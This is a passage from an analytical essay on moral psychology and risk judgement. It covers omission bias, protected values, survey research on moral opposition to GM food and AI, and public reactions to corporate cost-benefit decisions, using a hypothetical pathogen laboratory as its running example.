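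A laboratory that develops vaccines would betray people in a similar way if it started a pandemic. The hypothetical programme would save five lives for every expected death, so anyone who counts a death from a leak as more than five ordinary deaths will reject it. Participants who chose Car A to avoid betrayal gave a death caused by an air bag far more weight than that. A choice between cars may not predict a choice about pathogens. But the rule against betrayal fits a laboratory better than an air bag, because a laboratory has directors who make promises and can break them. If they hide a faulty seal and the pathogen escapes, they have betrayed the public in the ordinary sense.

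### Vaccines and harm by omission

Most people think it is worse to cause harm than to let the same harm happen. This is usually a good rule. A murderer typically wants his victim dead and makes sure of it, whereas someone who fails to rescue a drowning man usually has no wish for him to die. But this difference in motive disappears when a mother decides whether to vaccinate her child, because she wants the child to live whichever option she chooses.

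In a 1990 study, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children, and participants stated the highest number of vaccine deaths per 10,000 at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who only wanted to keep the child alive should accept any number below 10. Many participants set a much lower limit, about 5 on average. This preference for a greater risk from inaction over a smaller risk from action is called omission bias.

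If the vaccine kills 7 in 10,000 children and a country with a million children refuses it, the flu kills 1,000 children where the vaccine would have killed 700, so 300 more children die because of the refusal.

A limit of 5 implies that one death from the vaccine counts as much as two deaths from flu. At that ratio, the benefits of the laboratory's programme would still outweigh its harms, but at a ratio of 100, the minimum for choosing Car A, the harms would be many times greater than the benefits. The two ratios come from different experiments, neither of which concerned pandemics, but they suggest that betrayal could be a much stronger reason to reject the programme than the mere fact that it causes harm through action.

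The psychologist Christopher Anderson warned that the options in real decisions rarely differ only in whether someone acts. Vaccination, for example, also changes the existing situation, and many people see it as less natural than catching flu. He also suggested that people notice the results of their actions more than the results of doing nothing, and so come to believe that action is more dangerous than it is. If so, some parents who refuse real vaccines do have a distorted view of the facts. This explanation works less well for Ritov and Baron's participants, who were told the death rates, unless they didn't believe the figures.

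For people who did believe them, the dispute is moral. Sunstein accepted that his examples show no blunder if harmful acts really are much worse than harmful omissions. Many deontologists think they are, but their best arguments may not apply to vaccines. The legal scholar John Mikhail, for example, defends the common intuition that it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but wrong to throw someone in front of it. Throwing someone is an attack used as the means of saving the five, whereas the death caused by diverting the trolley is a side effect. Mikhail compares this with the laws of war, which forbid armies to target civilians but allow unintended civilian deaths that are proportionate to the military aim. Children killed by a vaccine also die as a side effect, as would the victims of a laboratory leak. A deontologist who objects to the laboratory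 therefore needs a different constraint, such as the one against endangering people without their consent.

A preference for omissions does not always favour caution about technology. A minister has to act to ban a promising treatment, but may feel that he has done nothing if he lets a risky project continue. Anderson also noted that people sometimes prefer to act, so we can't predict from an experiment on vaccines whether a regulator will favour action or omission.

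### Playing God

Critics of genetic modification and cloning often accuse scientists of playing God. Sunstein thinks that societies disagree about what a rule against playing God forbids and that their answers change over time. People have grown used to in vitro fertilisation, for example. He also thinks that people who don't believe in God follow a closely related rule against tampering with nature.

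The ethicist Leon Kass defended such reactions in an essay on human cloning, arguing that there is wisdom in repugnance and that people can feel a violation before they can explain it. Sunstein took no position on whether cloning is wrong, but he denied that repugnance could settle the question. He also doubted that the rule against interfering with human reproduction works well even in ordinary cases.

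The broader rule about nature is easier to defend. People have eaten some plants for thousands of years, so serious and immediate dangers would probably have come to light, while a new organism has no such record. Someone who cannot read the safety studies might do reasonably well by being suspicious of new interventions, particularly irreversible ones. The rule works poorly when there is good evidence about the new thing and the natural alternative is worse.

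Sunstein relied on research by Paul Rozin, a psychologist who studies attitudes to food. Rozin reported that people overestimate the cancer risk from pesticides and underestimate the risk from natural carcinogens. These are factual errors, and they are distortions if they are caused by the sense that pesticides are unnatural. Rozin also found that people prefer natural water to processed water even when the two are chemically identical. A person may simply like the thought of a mountain spring, just as she might prefer an original painting to a perfect copy. She is mistaken only if she thinks the spring water is safer.

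Opposition to genetically modified food is harder to classify. Sunstein attributes much of it to the rule against tampering with nature, and says this rule drives people's judgements even where there is little evidence of danger. Weirich suggests that the public may instead distrust safety assessments because the industry pays for them. He notes that people do not object to interfering with nature to prevent tooth decay, and suggests that they may hold only the milder belief that doing so is risky. If so, they are making a rough forecast, and better safety data could change their minds.

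Sunstein replied that Weirich had no evidence about how people reason and had merely replaced one set of heuristics with another. The first complaint is fair, but it also applies to Sunstein. He had no experiments that separated a dislike of tampering from distrust of the seed companies, and he called the existing research suggestive and asked for more experiments.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found in survey data that people who thought a technology interfered with nature tended to rate it as riskier. This belief helped to predict their ratings even after he accounted for how new and how dreadful they found the danger. But as with the Californian students who thought nuclear energy both immoral and harmful, the correlation doesn't show which belief came first.

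The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the rule in small pilot studies. Most people at first agreed with Kass's arguments against biotechnology. Tetlock then asked them to imagine that China was modifying its population's genes, had raised its average IQ to 165, and was winning the Nobel prizes and the Olympics. Opposition fell considerably, and most of those who still objected said the scenario was impossible. Their answer resembles moral coherence, since they kept the moral view and disputed the facts. Sunstein took such findings as a sign that strong moral intuitions weaken once people see what they would lose by following them. That may be true, but it does not show that the intuitions were mistaken, because people also give up good principles when they fear losing to a rival.

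### Fairness, consent and moral emotions

All of these examples rest on the assumption that people are trying to answer the analyst's question about deaths and that a moral rule gets in the way. The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks that the public often has a different question in mind. In his view, ordinary people's idea of risk includes whether they chose the danger, whether they can control it, and whether the people who face it also receive the benefits, as well as expected deaths.

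A hostile review of Sunstein's book *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues, drawing on Slovic and others, that the public often gets probabilities wrong but disagrees with experts mainly about trust and fairness. The reviewer, whose own book Sunstein had criticised, cites nuclear power in the United States, where a legal limit on liability excludes claims for 98% of the losses in a worst-case accident. A family living near a reactor could accept the official probability of a meltdown and still think it unfair to have to bear most of the loss.

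The same review objects to Sunstein's comparison between deaths from industrial toxins and deaths from poor diet and lack of exercise. Sunstein thought it irrational for the public to demand action on toxins, which he said killed 60,000 Americans a year, while showing little interest in programmes that encourage healthy living. The reviewer replies that people have a right to decide how much they exercise, but a factory has no right to put its waste into their water just because the danger is smaller. This seems a good reason to treat the two risks differently, but it doesn't justify overestimating how poisonous the water is, and Slovic's richer idea of risk doesn't make such an overestimate accurate.

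The public may also have good reason to doubt the analysts' numbers. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, experts make errors as serious as those of laypeople when they have no record of past accidents to rely on, and risk analyses are typically wrong by a factor of 10,000 to a million. The second claim cannot be true of every estimate. If the laboratory's figure of 1 in 1,000 were 10,000 times too low, the true probability would be 10, which is impossible. But a much smaller error would still reverse the verdict on the programme.

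Sabine Roeser, the philosopher who edited the volume containing Sunstein's 2010 essay, argues that emotions such as indignation and sympathy help people notice unfairness or a lack of consent, which a calculation of deaths leaves out. For example, a woman might feel indignant when she learns that the laboratory will be in a poor district while the vaccines go to wealthier countries. Her indignation draws her attention to a real feature of the plan that an analyst who feels nothing might never ask about.

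Facts can sometimes show that an emotion like hers is mistaken. Suppose the residents voted for the laboratory after an honest public debate and will receive the vaccines first. If she now accepts that the plan is fair but still feels that someone is exploiting them, her indignation is no longer justified.

Sunstein could accept much of this. In reply to his critics, he denied that emotion and reason are opposites and said that jurors who are outraged by a company's conduct have reasons for their outrage. His weak consequentialism allows rights violations to count among the bad results of a policy. He accepted that distribution can sometimes justify departing from a cost-benefit calculation, such as when the rich enjoy the benefits and the poor bear the costs. He did not accept that a feeling must be right because it is strong and survives argument.

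The psychologists Karen Bartsch and Jennifer Cole Wright compared moral maturity to skill at chess. An experienced player often sees a good move at once, without working through rules, and a mature person may see what is right in the same way. Sunstein agreed that the best moral thinkers respond quickly and well, but he saw this as a point in favour of maturity rather than heuristics. Chess players learn by losing thousands of games, and nobody has had comparable practice with risks to millions of people. People do have long experience of broken promises and unfair shares, so their feelings are more likely to be reliable about whether the laboratory has treated its neighbours fairly than about whether a danger of that size is worth accepting.

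## Opposition to a technology whatever its effects

Under Barbara Fried's test, a rule counts as a principle only after people have examined it carefully. Psychologists have tried a quicker test, asking opponents of a technology whether they would still oppose it if its benefits were great and its risks small. A surprising number say yes. Some researchers conclude that evidence about safety will not change these people's minds, but people might give that answer for several other reasons.

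### Protected values

People will give up some of most things they care about for a large enough benefit. A man who loves his garden, for example, might give up part of it for a road to a hospital. In 1997 Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people say they would not trade for any benefit, which they called *protected values*. Their examples included objections to destroying natural forests and driving species to extinction, and to using genetic engineering to make people more intelligent. Someone with a protected value against destroying the forest says that no benefit, in money or anything else, could make it acceptable.

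Baron and Spranca thought that such people follow a rule about what they may do, rather than placing a very high value on the forest. If so, they should care more about whether they take part in the destruction than about how many trees fall. They should also get angry when somebody proposes a trade, and try to deny that they are giving anything up by refusing, for example by insisting that the timber is worthless. In a series of experiments, participants who refused to trade a value tended to react in these ways. Deciding that the timber is worthless because felling the trees is wrong would be an example of moral coherence.

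Later researchers turned these ideas into a short set of survey statements for people who oppose a practice. Respondents are consequence-insensitive if they agree that the authorities should prohibit the practice however great its benefits and however minor its risks. They also say whether allowing a little of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much (quantity insensitivity), and whether it would be wrong even in a country where everybody accepted it (universalism).

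Only the statement about benefits and risks directly tests whether someone cares about results. Universalism separates moral opinions from tastes and customs, but it has little to do with consequentialism, since a utilitarian would also say that torturing people for fun is wrong even in a country that approves of it. There is also little reason to expect a deontologist to be insensitive to quantity. The priest who rejects the laboratory can think that gambling with 10 million lives is forbidden and that doing it twice is worse.

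People may also say "never" without having thought much about it. Baron and Leshner reported in 2000 that people who had called a value absolute often changed their minds after thinking about counterexamples. Many would also accept a small enough chance of damage to the value in return for a large enough benefit. This matters for dangerous technology because its harms are usually possible rather than certain. A person who says that nobody may ever kill a bystander to save others might still allow a factory that has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing one.

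### Genetically modified food

In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin surveyed a sample of Americans that matched the population by gender, age and income. They found that 64% opposed genetically modified food, and that 71% of these opponents wanted it prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. These absolute opponents made up about 45% of the whole sample, and were more disgusted than other opponents at the thought of eating such food. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers controlled for participants' estimates of risk and benefit. They concluded that many opponents are insensitive to evidence and that arguments about safety would not persuade them.

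Edward Royzman, Corey Cusimano and colleagues disputed this in two papers. In 2017 they argued that Scott and her colleagues had not measured disgust properly and that fear was a better explanation. In 2020 they defended the simpler view that people oppose genetically modified food because they think it is unsafe and not very useful. On this view, a survey respondent who chooses the absolute answer may still be objecting to harm she expects.

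A woman might believe that modified maize causes cancer. If researchers ask her in a questionnaire to suppose that the risks are minor, this will sound to her like something a seed company would say, so she will answer based on her own belief and tick "prohibit". The researchers will count her as an absolutist, even though her opposition depends entirely on consequences.

The findings about disgust do not rule this out. A few questions about risk and benefit capture only part of what people fear, and a person who thinks a food is contaminated will probably also find it disgusting. Disgust could then predict support for a ban because it reflects fears that the risk questions missed. Royzman and his colleagues seem to be right that the survey cannot show what opponents would do if they really came to believe the food was safe. But their argument does not show that absolute opponents are rare,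 and some people surely object to altering genes as such.

### Moral opposition to AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a later preprint by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht, Inbar and colleagues, applies the same measures to AI. It first examines moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines moralized AI about as much as they did vaccines and genetically modified organisms, with surges after the launch of the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. This is evidence about what newspapers print, and it doesn't distinguish objections on principle from objections to AI's effects. A headline about pensioners losing money to a chatbot scam, for example, would use moral words to report a harm.

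The opinion surveys address the question more directly. In representative samples of Americans, between 6% and 44% opposed a given use of AI outright. Most of these opponents showed consequence-insensitivity, quantity insensitivity and universalism. Opponents who answered this way could be little more than 3% of the public for the least controversial use. For the least popular use, they could be at most 44% of the sample, about the same share as the absolute opponents of genetically modified food. In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* that covered four uses, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits when they judged AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not when they judged the fourth use.

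People's attitudes to different uses of AI were also correlated. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues analysed them with structural equation modelling, a statistical method for testing whether a few unobserved variables could account for the correlations between many answers. A model with a single variable fitted best, and they interpret that variable as a general moral feeling about AI. People who weighed up each use separately would presumably like some and dislike others, because software that drafts contracts has very different risks and benefits from software that acts as a girlfriend.

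But a general belief about effects could produce the same pattern. A man who thinks that AI companies are dishonest and that their products make things up will expect bad results from both the contract and the girlfriend, so his objections to the two will go together as closely as those of someone who finds AI repellent. The early version also took the single factor to support the idea that moral attitudes come first and shape later rationalisations, but correlations alone cannot establish that order.

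Participants who moralized AI typically explained their views in practical terms. Some may have had a moral objection underneath, like the neighbour who finds the laboratory arrogant but talks about the chance of disaster. Others may have objected for the practical reasons they gave. If someone complains about AI's mistakes, hears that they have become rarer, and then complains about its electricity use, she may be rationalising, or she may have had both reasons from the start.

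Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited participants back 75 and 573 days after the surveys to do a grading task in which using AI was to their advantage. AI use was 42% lower for each additional standard deviation in a person's earlier moralization score. For example, if people with average scores used AI on 50 of 100 occasions, people one standard deviation above them would use it on 29.

This is good evidence that the survey answers expressed lasting attitudes. Someone who had only wanted to sound principled would have had little reason to give up a benefit more than a year later. It is not evidence that the attitudes are mistaken, since a vegetarian who turns down a free steak also gives something up, and people don't consider that an error. The refusals may not all have been moral, because a participant who doubted that the AI could grade well would also have avoided it.

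### Why people accept some uses and reject others

People who dislike AI in general still have to decide how bad each use is. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, looked for the features that affect this judgement. They listed 50 personal and 50 organisational uses, from having a romantic relationship with a robot to letting AI determine criminal sentences. The list also covered how people treat AI itself, such as thanking an assistant.

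In a pilot study, 120 Americans judged an earlier list of uses against 12 moral considerations. Eriksson and colleagues kept the five that best predicted whether people found a use acceptable, which were whether it is risky, creates benefit, is dishonest, is unnatural, and reduces accountability. In the main study, each of 589 Americans saw 12 uses, ticked which of these five qualities applied to each, and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The proportions of people who ticked each quality for a use predicted its average acceptability very accurately.

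Risk and benefit therefore seem to matter to the public, along with qualities such as unnaturalness that are not obviously about results. This is compatible with the single moral factor, because some people may object to every use of AI while nearly everyone finds an AI judge worse than an AI timetable. Differences between uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in Eriksson and colleagues' acceptability ratings, so much of the rest could come from differences between people.

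Participants may also have ticked "risky" because they already disapproved. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged opinions of a use's qualities, giving equal weight to the people who found the use acceptable and the people who found it unacceptable. This prevents the larger group from determining the result, but it doesn't remove a bias that both groups share. If nearly everybody finds robot lovers distasteful, even people who would allow them may be too quick to call them dangerous.

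Asking people to imagine a better technology shows more directly how far their opposition depends on performance. Simon Friis and James Riley, whose abstract appears in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), distinguish objections to how well AI works, which fade as it improves, from objections of principle, which persist however capable it becomes. In their survey, 2,357 Americans considered 940 occupations. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, they accepted automation for about 30% of the occupations as things stand, and for 58% when they imagined AI that was cheaper and more efficient than a human. Almost all respondents accepted AI as a tool to help people work.

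Of every 70 occupations that participants would not hand over to a machine today, they would hand over 28 if the machine were good enough, so their opposition in those cases depended on results. The other 42 are harder to interpret, because an objection that persists however well a technology performs can still be about its consequences. Some participants may think that a machine should never be a priest or a nurse. Others may worry about how priests and nurses would earn a living, and cheaper, more efficient AI makes that worry worse.

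### What people mean when they say they would not change their minds

A respondent who says no benefit would make her accept a technology may hold an absolute value, as the priest does. The priest accepts the official figures, so a critic who calls him biased needs a moral argument.

She may instead mean that no benefit she can picture would be enough. Suppose she counts each expected death from the laboratory as 1,000 ordinary deaths. The programme's 10,000 expected deaths then count as 10 million, so she would accept the programme if it saved more than 10 million lives. A survey that mentions "great benefits" is unlikely to make her think of a number that large. She will tick the same box as the priest, although a large enough benefit would change her mind.

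Or she may not believe the hypothetical. Suppose a survey asks the former employee, who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 50, whether she would still object if tests had proved the programme safe. She has watched the managers cover up leaks, and thinks there would be a 30% chance that they were doing it again. Even if the danger is zero whenever the tests are honest, she still faces a probability of

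0.3 × 1/50 = 0.006,

or 60,000 expected deaths. This is more than the 50,000 lives that the programme would save, so she refuses on a simple count of lives. She would do the same at any level of doubt above 25%. The researchers would record her as indifferent to consequences.

Outside academic philosophy, people seldom accept a supposition just because someone asks them to. For instance, most of those who resisted Philip Tetlock's story about genetic enhancement in China called it impossible. A respondent may therefore still doubt that a technology is safe when the question tells her to assume it is, though one could complain that she has ignored the instructions.

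Some respondents may also choose the absolute answer because it is the strongest one on offer. A musician who is furious about AI songs may agree that a ban should hold "no matter what" to show how strongly she feels. Baron and Leshner's participants, who gave up absolute values once they thought of exceptions, may have first endorsed them for a similar reason.

None of these answers is a distortion in itself. Researchers could ask people who say they oppose a technology whatever its effects how likely they thought the harm was when they answered. If many still had a large danger in mind, the survey would have measured distrust as well as principle, and it would be worth finding out whether the distrust had any basis.

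### Whether opposing AI on principle is reasonable

Oldemburgo de Mello has also written about moral opposition to AI for a general audience. In June 2026 she published an essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, whose title states her complaint. Inzlicht, who introduced the essay, wrote that attitudes to AI had turned from preferences into something closer to good versus evil, and that people sometimes refuse to examine their strong opinions about it.

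Critics of AI can fairly answer the complaint by pointing out that the surveys and the grading task measured members of the public, not how willing AI companies are to listen or to change their plans. The results therefore cannot show that critics are harder to draw into discussion than the companies are. Some critics may also have left the conversation because it did not address their objection. If an illustrator says that a company had no right to use her drawings, and the company replies with figures on productivity, she has little reason to stay.

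Critics who want to influence companies and governments have a strong reason to get their facts right. Companies can easily dismiss a campaign that exaggerates how much water a chatbot uses, and dismissal is especially damaging to a campaign with little money or power. Someone who objects on principle has even less excuse for exaggerating, because her objection doesn't depend on the false claim.

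In August, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) considered in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* whether deontological opposition to AI is reasonable. She grants that it could be, then asks whether it actually is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works.

Facts about AI can matter a great deal to someone who ignores its benefits. Suppose the illustrator opposes AI pictures because companies trained their models on artists' work without permission. No benefit to the public would change her mind, so a survey would class her as consequence-insensitive. But she might have no objection to a model whose makers had asked and paid every artist, and she could be factually wrong about whether a company had done so. She cannot express this concern in the survey because its statements do not mention permission. Scott, Inbar and Rozin inferred too quickly that opponents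 who ignore risks and benefits also ignore evidence.

A man who says that pictures made by a machine are wrong, and cannot name any fact that would change his mind, has a less reasonable position than the illustrator, who can say what her objection depends on so that other people can check it. He might be right, but if he is wrong, nobody can help him find out. Majorities in many societies have felt equally certain that homosexuality is an abomination, and evidence that it harms nobody could not move people who thought it wrong in itself. But abolitionists who thought slavery wrong whatever its economic benefits did not need to reconsider each time a planter produced new figures for cotton. Refusing to trade a value for benefits therefore doesn't show whether someone is right or badly wrong.

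### From AI art to catastrophic risk

The surveys of moral opposition to AI mostly concern art, companionship and legal work. An illustrator may lose her living to AI pictures, but that is a far smaller harm than the deaths of 10 million people. People may be either more or less willing to compromise when the stakes are that high, and their answers about pictures give little indication of which.

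*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of nine countries, asked respondents how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. The survey treats agreement as principled opposition, rather than opposition based on expected results such as civilian deaths. But a respondent could call these weapons morally unacceptable because she expects them to kill civilians. *Beyond Killer Robots* acknowledges that testing whether opposition depends on expected results would require questions that vary the weapons' performance, their legality or the harm to civilians. Autonomous weapons are also designed to kill people, whereas the danger from a laboratory or a reactor is that something goes wrong.

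Researchers could not use the usual question unchanged for a catastrophic risk, because it would misclassify people. The priest would say no if asked whether he would oppose the laboratory even if it were proved safe. He objects to gambling with other people's lives, and a safe programme would not involve that. The survey would count him as someone who cares only about results, although he is the only person in the example who refuses purely on principle. The former employee, who does count lives, would say yes because she wouldn't trust the proof.

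A better survey would keep the risk at 1 in 1,000 and raise the benefit from 50,000 lives to 500,000 and then to 50 million. The priest would refuse every time. The insurer, who gives extra weight to the worst outcome, would probably accept once the benefit was large enough, and so would the respondent who counts each expected death 1,000 times. The researchers would also need to ask people at each step what probability of disaster they had in mind. Otherwise the former employee, still assuming 1 in 50, would look more cautious than she is.

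## Judging organisations by character and motive

The former employee judges the danger of the laboratory by its managers, whom she has seen hiding leaks. Many people judge dangerous projects by asking what sort of people run them. Some psychologists think this is how people make moral judgements in general.

### Acts as signs of character

Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* that people judging an act often want to know whether the person who did it is good or bad, rather than whether the act was right. People need to know whom they can rely on, and an act gives them clues about how someone will behave in future, so even a harmless act can count heavily against a person.

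In one experiment that Uhlmann and colleagues describe, participants imagined hiring a corporate executive. They would rather pay one candidate an extra $1 million in salary than hire another who had asked for a $40,000 marble table. Participants thought that a man who asked for the table would put himself before the company. People learn most about someone's character from acts that are rare or extreme and have few innocent explanations. They also learn more from bad acts than from good ones, because someone who gives to charity may only want to look generous.

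People can approve of an act and still think badly of the person who did it. In another experiment, a hospital administrator could pay for a costly operation for one little boy or buy equipment that would save many more lives later. Participants thought he was right to buy the equipment and that it even made him a better leader. But they thought he had a worse character than an administrator who saved the boy, because he seemed to lack empathy. Similarly, people might accept the arithmetic of a director who approves the laboratory because it saves 40,000 lives on balance, but still call him heartless.

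Opinions of character also affect factual judgements. The psychologist Mark Alicke found that people were more likely to blame a complicated car accident on a speeding driver if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine rather than a present. In another experiment, participants who read about a customer leaving a restaurant without paying remembered the bill as larger if he had done it on purpose than if he had forgotten.

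Alicke regards such effects as biases. Uhlmann and colleagues reply that nobody should call them irrational without showing that the person's character is irrelevant to the question. This is a reasonable defence of the people who blamed the driver, since a man with cocaine in his car may well drive more recklessly. It doesn't work for the restaurant bill, because participants had read what the meal cost and the customer's dishonesty didn't raise the price.

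Landy and Uhlmann (2018), in *Morality is Personal*, report that results supporting the person-centred view are highly replicable, though they support the view themselves. Most of the experiments also concern individuals, whereas a company consists of many people with different characters, and the managers who hid a leak may have left before the next one.

### Trusting people who refuse to trade lives

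The administrator's reputation suffered because he let one person die to save others. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested whether people also trust someone less for reasoning this way. Participants learned that another person had answered the footbridge dilemma by saying either that it was right to push the large man to save five workers, or that "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences."

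Participants then played a trust game with that person. They received some money and could send any share of it to the other player. The experimenter multiplied whatever they sent, and the other player decided how much to give back. Participants sent 59% of their money to players who had refused to push the man, but only 40% to players who would have pushed him. Participants who would have pushed the man themselves trusted both kinds of player about equally, so people were not simply favouring those who agreed with them.

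Everett and colleagues suggest that someone who treats moral rules as binding seems more likely to keep an agreement. For example, a person who thinks stealing is always wrong is probably less likely to steal than one who first works out whether stealing would do more good.

The preference depended on the dilemma. When the choice was whether to divert the trolley onto a track with one worker on it, participants did not send significantly more money to players who refused, and 64% preferred a partner who would divert it. In another dilemma, a trapped soldier begged his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. Participants sent more money to players who thought the commander should kill him than to those who said killing is always wrong. People therefore seem to distrust those who would use a person or override his wishes, rather than everyone who would cause a death.

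It is unclear which of these dilemmas the laboratory resembles. Its victims would die as a side effect, like the worker on the other track. But the strangers it endangers were safe from it until it opened, like the man on the footbridge, whereas the worker was already standing on a railway line. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one successful replication of the main finding, which concerns whom people trust rather than who deserves trust.

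### Punishing companies for weighing lives against costs

Companies that make dangerous products can hardly avoid trading lives against other things. A carmaker could always spend more on safety, but at some point it has to stop. To help decide where, economists use the *value of a statistical life*. If each of 10,000 people would pay $900 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

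Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how people respond when a company weighs the cost of a safety improvement against its benefits. Almost 500 Americans eligible for jury service read about a car accident. In some versions, the company had made this comparison and decided against the improvement. Participants considered whether the company should pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim.

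Participants were no less likely to award punitive damages even when the company's analysis was sound, according to the published summary. An earlier summary said such analyses made these awards more common. In both summaries, the penalty rose when the company put a higher value on life. Viscusi thinks jurors used the company's figure as a starting point. To make a company feel the punishment, jurors may award $2 million when it values a life at $1 million, but $10 million when it values a life at $7 million. The second company would pay more, even though it would have been willing to spend more on safety.

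Sunstein explains such reactions with a "cold-heart heuristic", by which people condemn anyone who knowingly causes deaths. The rule works well in ordinary life, where someone who does something he knows will kill a neighbour is a monster. It works less well for a government that builds a motorway knowing that people will die on it.

Sunstein imagined two companies that each sell a product to ten million customers and could make it safe for $100 million. Company A knows that its product will kill ten people. Company B knows that its product carries a one in a million risk of death for each customer, which also means ten expected deaths, so there is almost no difference between the companies. Sunstein predicted that people would punish Company A more severely, but he had not tested this. As Rachlinski puts it, cost-benefit analysis makes hidden deaths visible, so the people who use it seem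 callous even if they are trying to reduce deaths. A laboratory director who announces 10,000 expected deaths will probably sound worse than one who promises that the same programme's risk is tiny.

Viscusi thinks the real cases show the same problem, but jurors in those cases may have had better reasons. In the 1970s, Ford decided against an $11 change to its Pinto that would have made fires less likely after a crash. MacCoun notes in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Ford expected the change could prevent almost 200 deaths from burns. Ford valued each death at only $200,000, so the total cost of $137.5 million seemed too high. At $1 million per death, the benefits would have exceeded the cost, so anyone who thought that Ford had valued its customers' lives too low was right, even by an economist's standards. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages,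 though the Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives* puts the amount Ford eventually had to pay at $3.5 million.

The Chrysler case is also a poor example of jurors punishing a sensible calculation. In 1994 a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan and killed when its rear door opened in a crash. Viscusi suggests that jurors compared the $0.50 cost of a better latch with a dead child and ignored how unlikely the accident was. But fitting the better latch to a million vans would have cost $600,000, including $100,000 for new tools, so preventing a single death would have justified it. Chrysler maintained that the original latch posed no significant risk, while the family's lawyers accused the company of hiding the defect. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages and may have been punishing concealment.

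It is also unclear whether the participants in Viscusi's experiment made a factual error. Viscusi suspected hindsight bias, which makes people overestimate how predictable an accident was once they know it happened. MacCoun replied that every participant knew about the accident, whether or not the company had analysed the risk. Viscusi also had no evidence that participants who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more probable. They may have thought that a company deserves more blame if it knowingly accepts deaths to save money, a moral view that many people would still hold after learning some economics.

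### Whether punishment makes companies look away

Someone who cares about results can accept that the jurors' anger is sincere and coherent, and still worry that companies may stop studying a danger if they expect juries to punish them for studying it.

In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) thinks this happened at General Motors. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against the company after passengers were badly burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because GM had compared the costs of fires with the costs of preventing them. GM later sold cars with an ignition switch that could turn the engine off while the car was moving. In 2007 it considered a recall and estimated the cost at about $100 million, but apparently nobody estimated how many lives the recall would save. GM eventually attributed 124 deaths to the switch. At the $9.1 million per life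 that the American government used for transport policy, the recall would have been worthwhile if it had prevented 11 of them.

GM had also told staff not to write words such as "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety" in company documents. This fits Viscusi's theory, but a company that feared lawsuits of any kind might have banned the same words. GM also had an obvious reason to avoid a recall, the $100 million. One company's history isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A better test would be whether carmakers reduced their safety research after large jury awards against their competitors.

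Better instructions to jurors may not solve the problem. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reports that mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions he had designed to produce economically efficient awards. He would instead keep an analysis out of court if it valued lives as highly as government agencies do and found that the safety measure was not worth its cost. Ford's analysis would not have qualified. A company could still get the answer it wanted by underestimating the chance of an accident, so someone would have to check its probabilities too. Courts could also discourage ignorance by punishing companies that fail to investigate an obvious danger.

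The laboratory's directors face the same incentive. If they expect public fury whenever they publish a risk estimate, they may decide not to make one. Outsiders would then find it much harder to learn whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50.

### Mixed motives and hypocrisy

People also think less of someone who does good for selfish reasons, and sometimes judge them more harshly than someone who does no good at all. George Newman and Daylian Cain called this *tainted altruism* in 2014. In one of their experiments, a man tried to win a woman's affection by volunteering at the homeless shelter where she worked or, in another version, by taking a job at her coffee shop. Participants judged him more harshly when he volunteered, even though he was helping homeless people. Newman and Cain think that his volunteering made people imagine how a truly unselfish man would have behaved, and that they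 did not make that comparison when he worked at the coffee shop.

Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued in 2017 that when someone condemns a wrong, others assume that person does not commit it, so hypocrites mislead people about their own behaviour. In their studies, participants disliked hypocrites more than people who lied outright about their own conduct, but did not think badly of people who condemned something and admitted to doing it anyway.

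Neither group tested a company that warns of a danger while helping to create it, so any prediction about such a company is an inference. The research on tainted altruism suggests that people will judge an AI company more harshly if it claims to be making the technology safer than if it openly wants only to make money. The research on hypocrisy suggests that candour should help, because a company that warns about AI and admits that its own work adds to the danger resembles the people who confessed. It also suggests that a company will be judged harshly if it lets the public believe it is holding back and is then found to be racing ahead. But people may be less forgiving of an admitted fault when it endangers millions of lives.

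These reactions could mislead someone who is comparing the risks two companies pose. Suppose two firms run identical reactors, and only one warns that reactors are dangerous. Its neighbours may reasonably find it hypocritical, but the warning has not made its reactor more likely to melt down. It might even be the safer operator, if its engineers look harder for faults because they take the danger seriously. Or the firm might be using the warning to win trust it has not earned. Inspection reports would help to show which firm is safer.

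### How much character should change an estimate

Character can still be good evidence about danger. Suppose that a careless operator would run the laboratory with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and a careful operator with a 1 in 1,000 chance. An observer who thinks there is a 20% chance that the directors are careless should put the risk at

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%,

or 28,000 expected deaths. The programme would still save more lives than it cost. If she learns something that raises the chance of carelessness to 50%, the risk becomes

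0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.55%,

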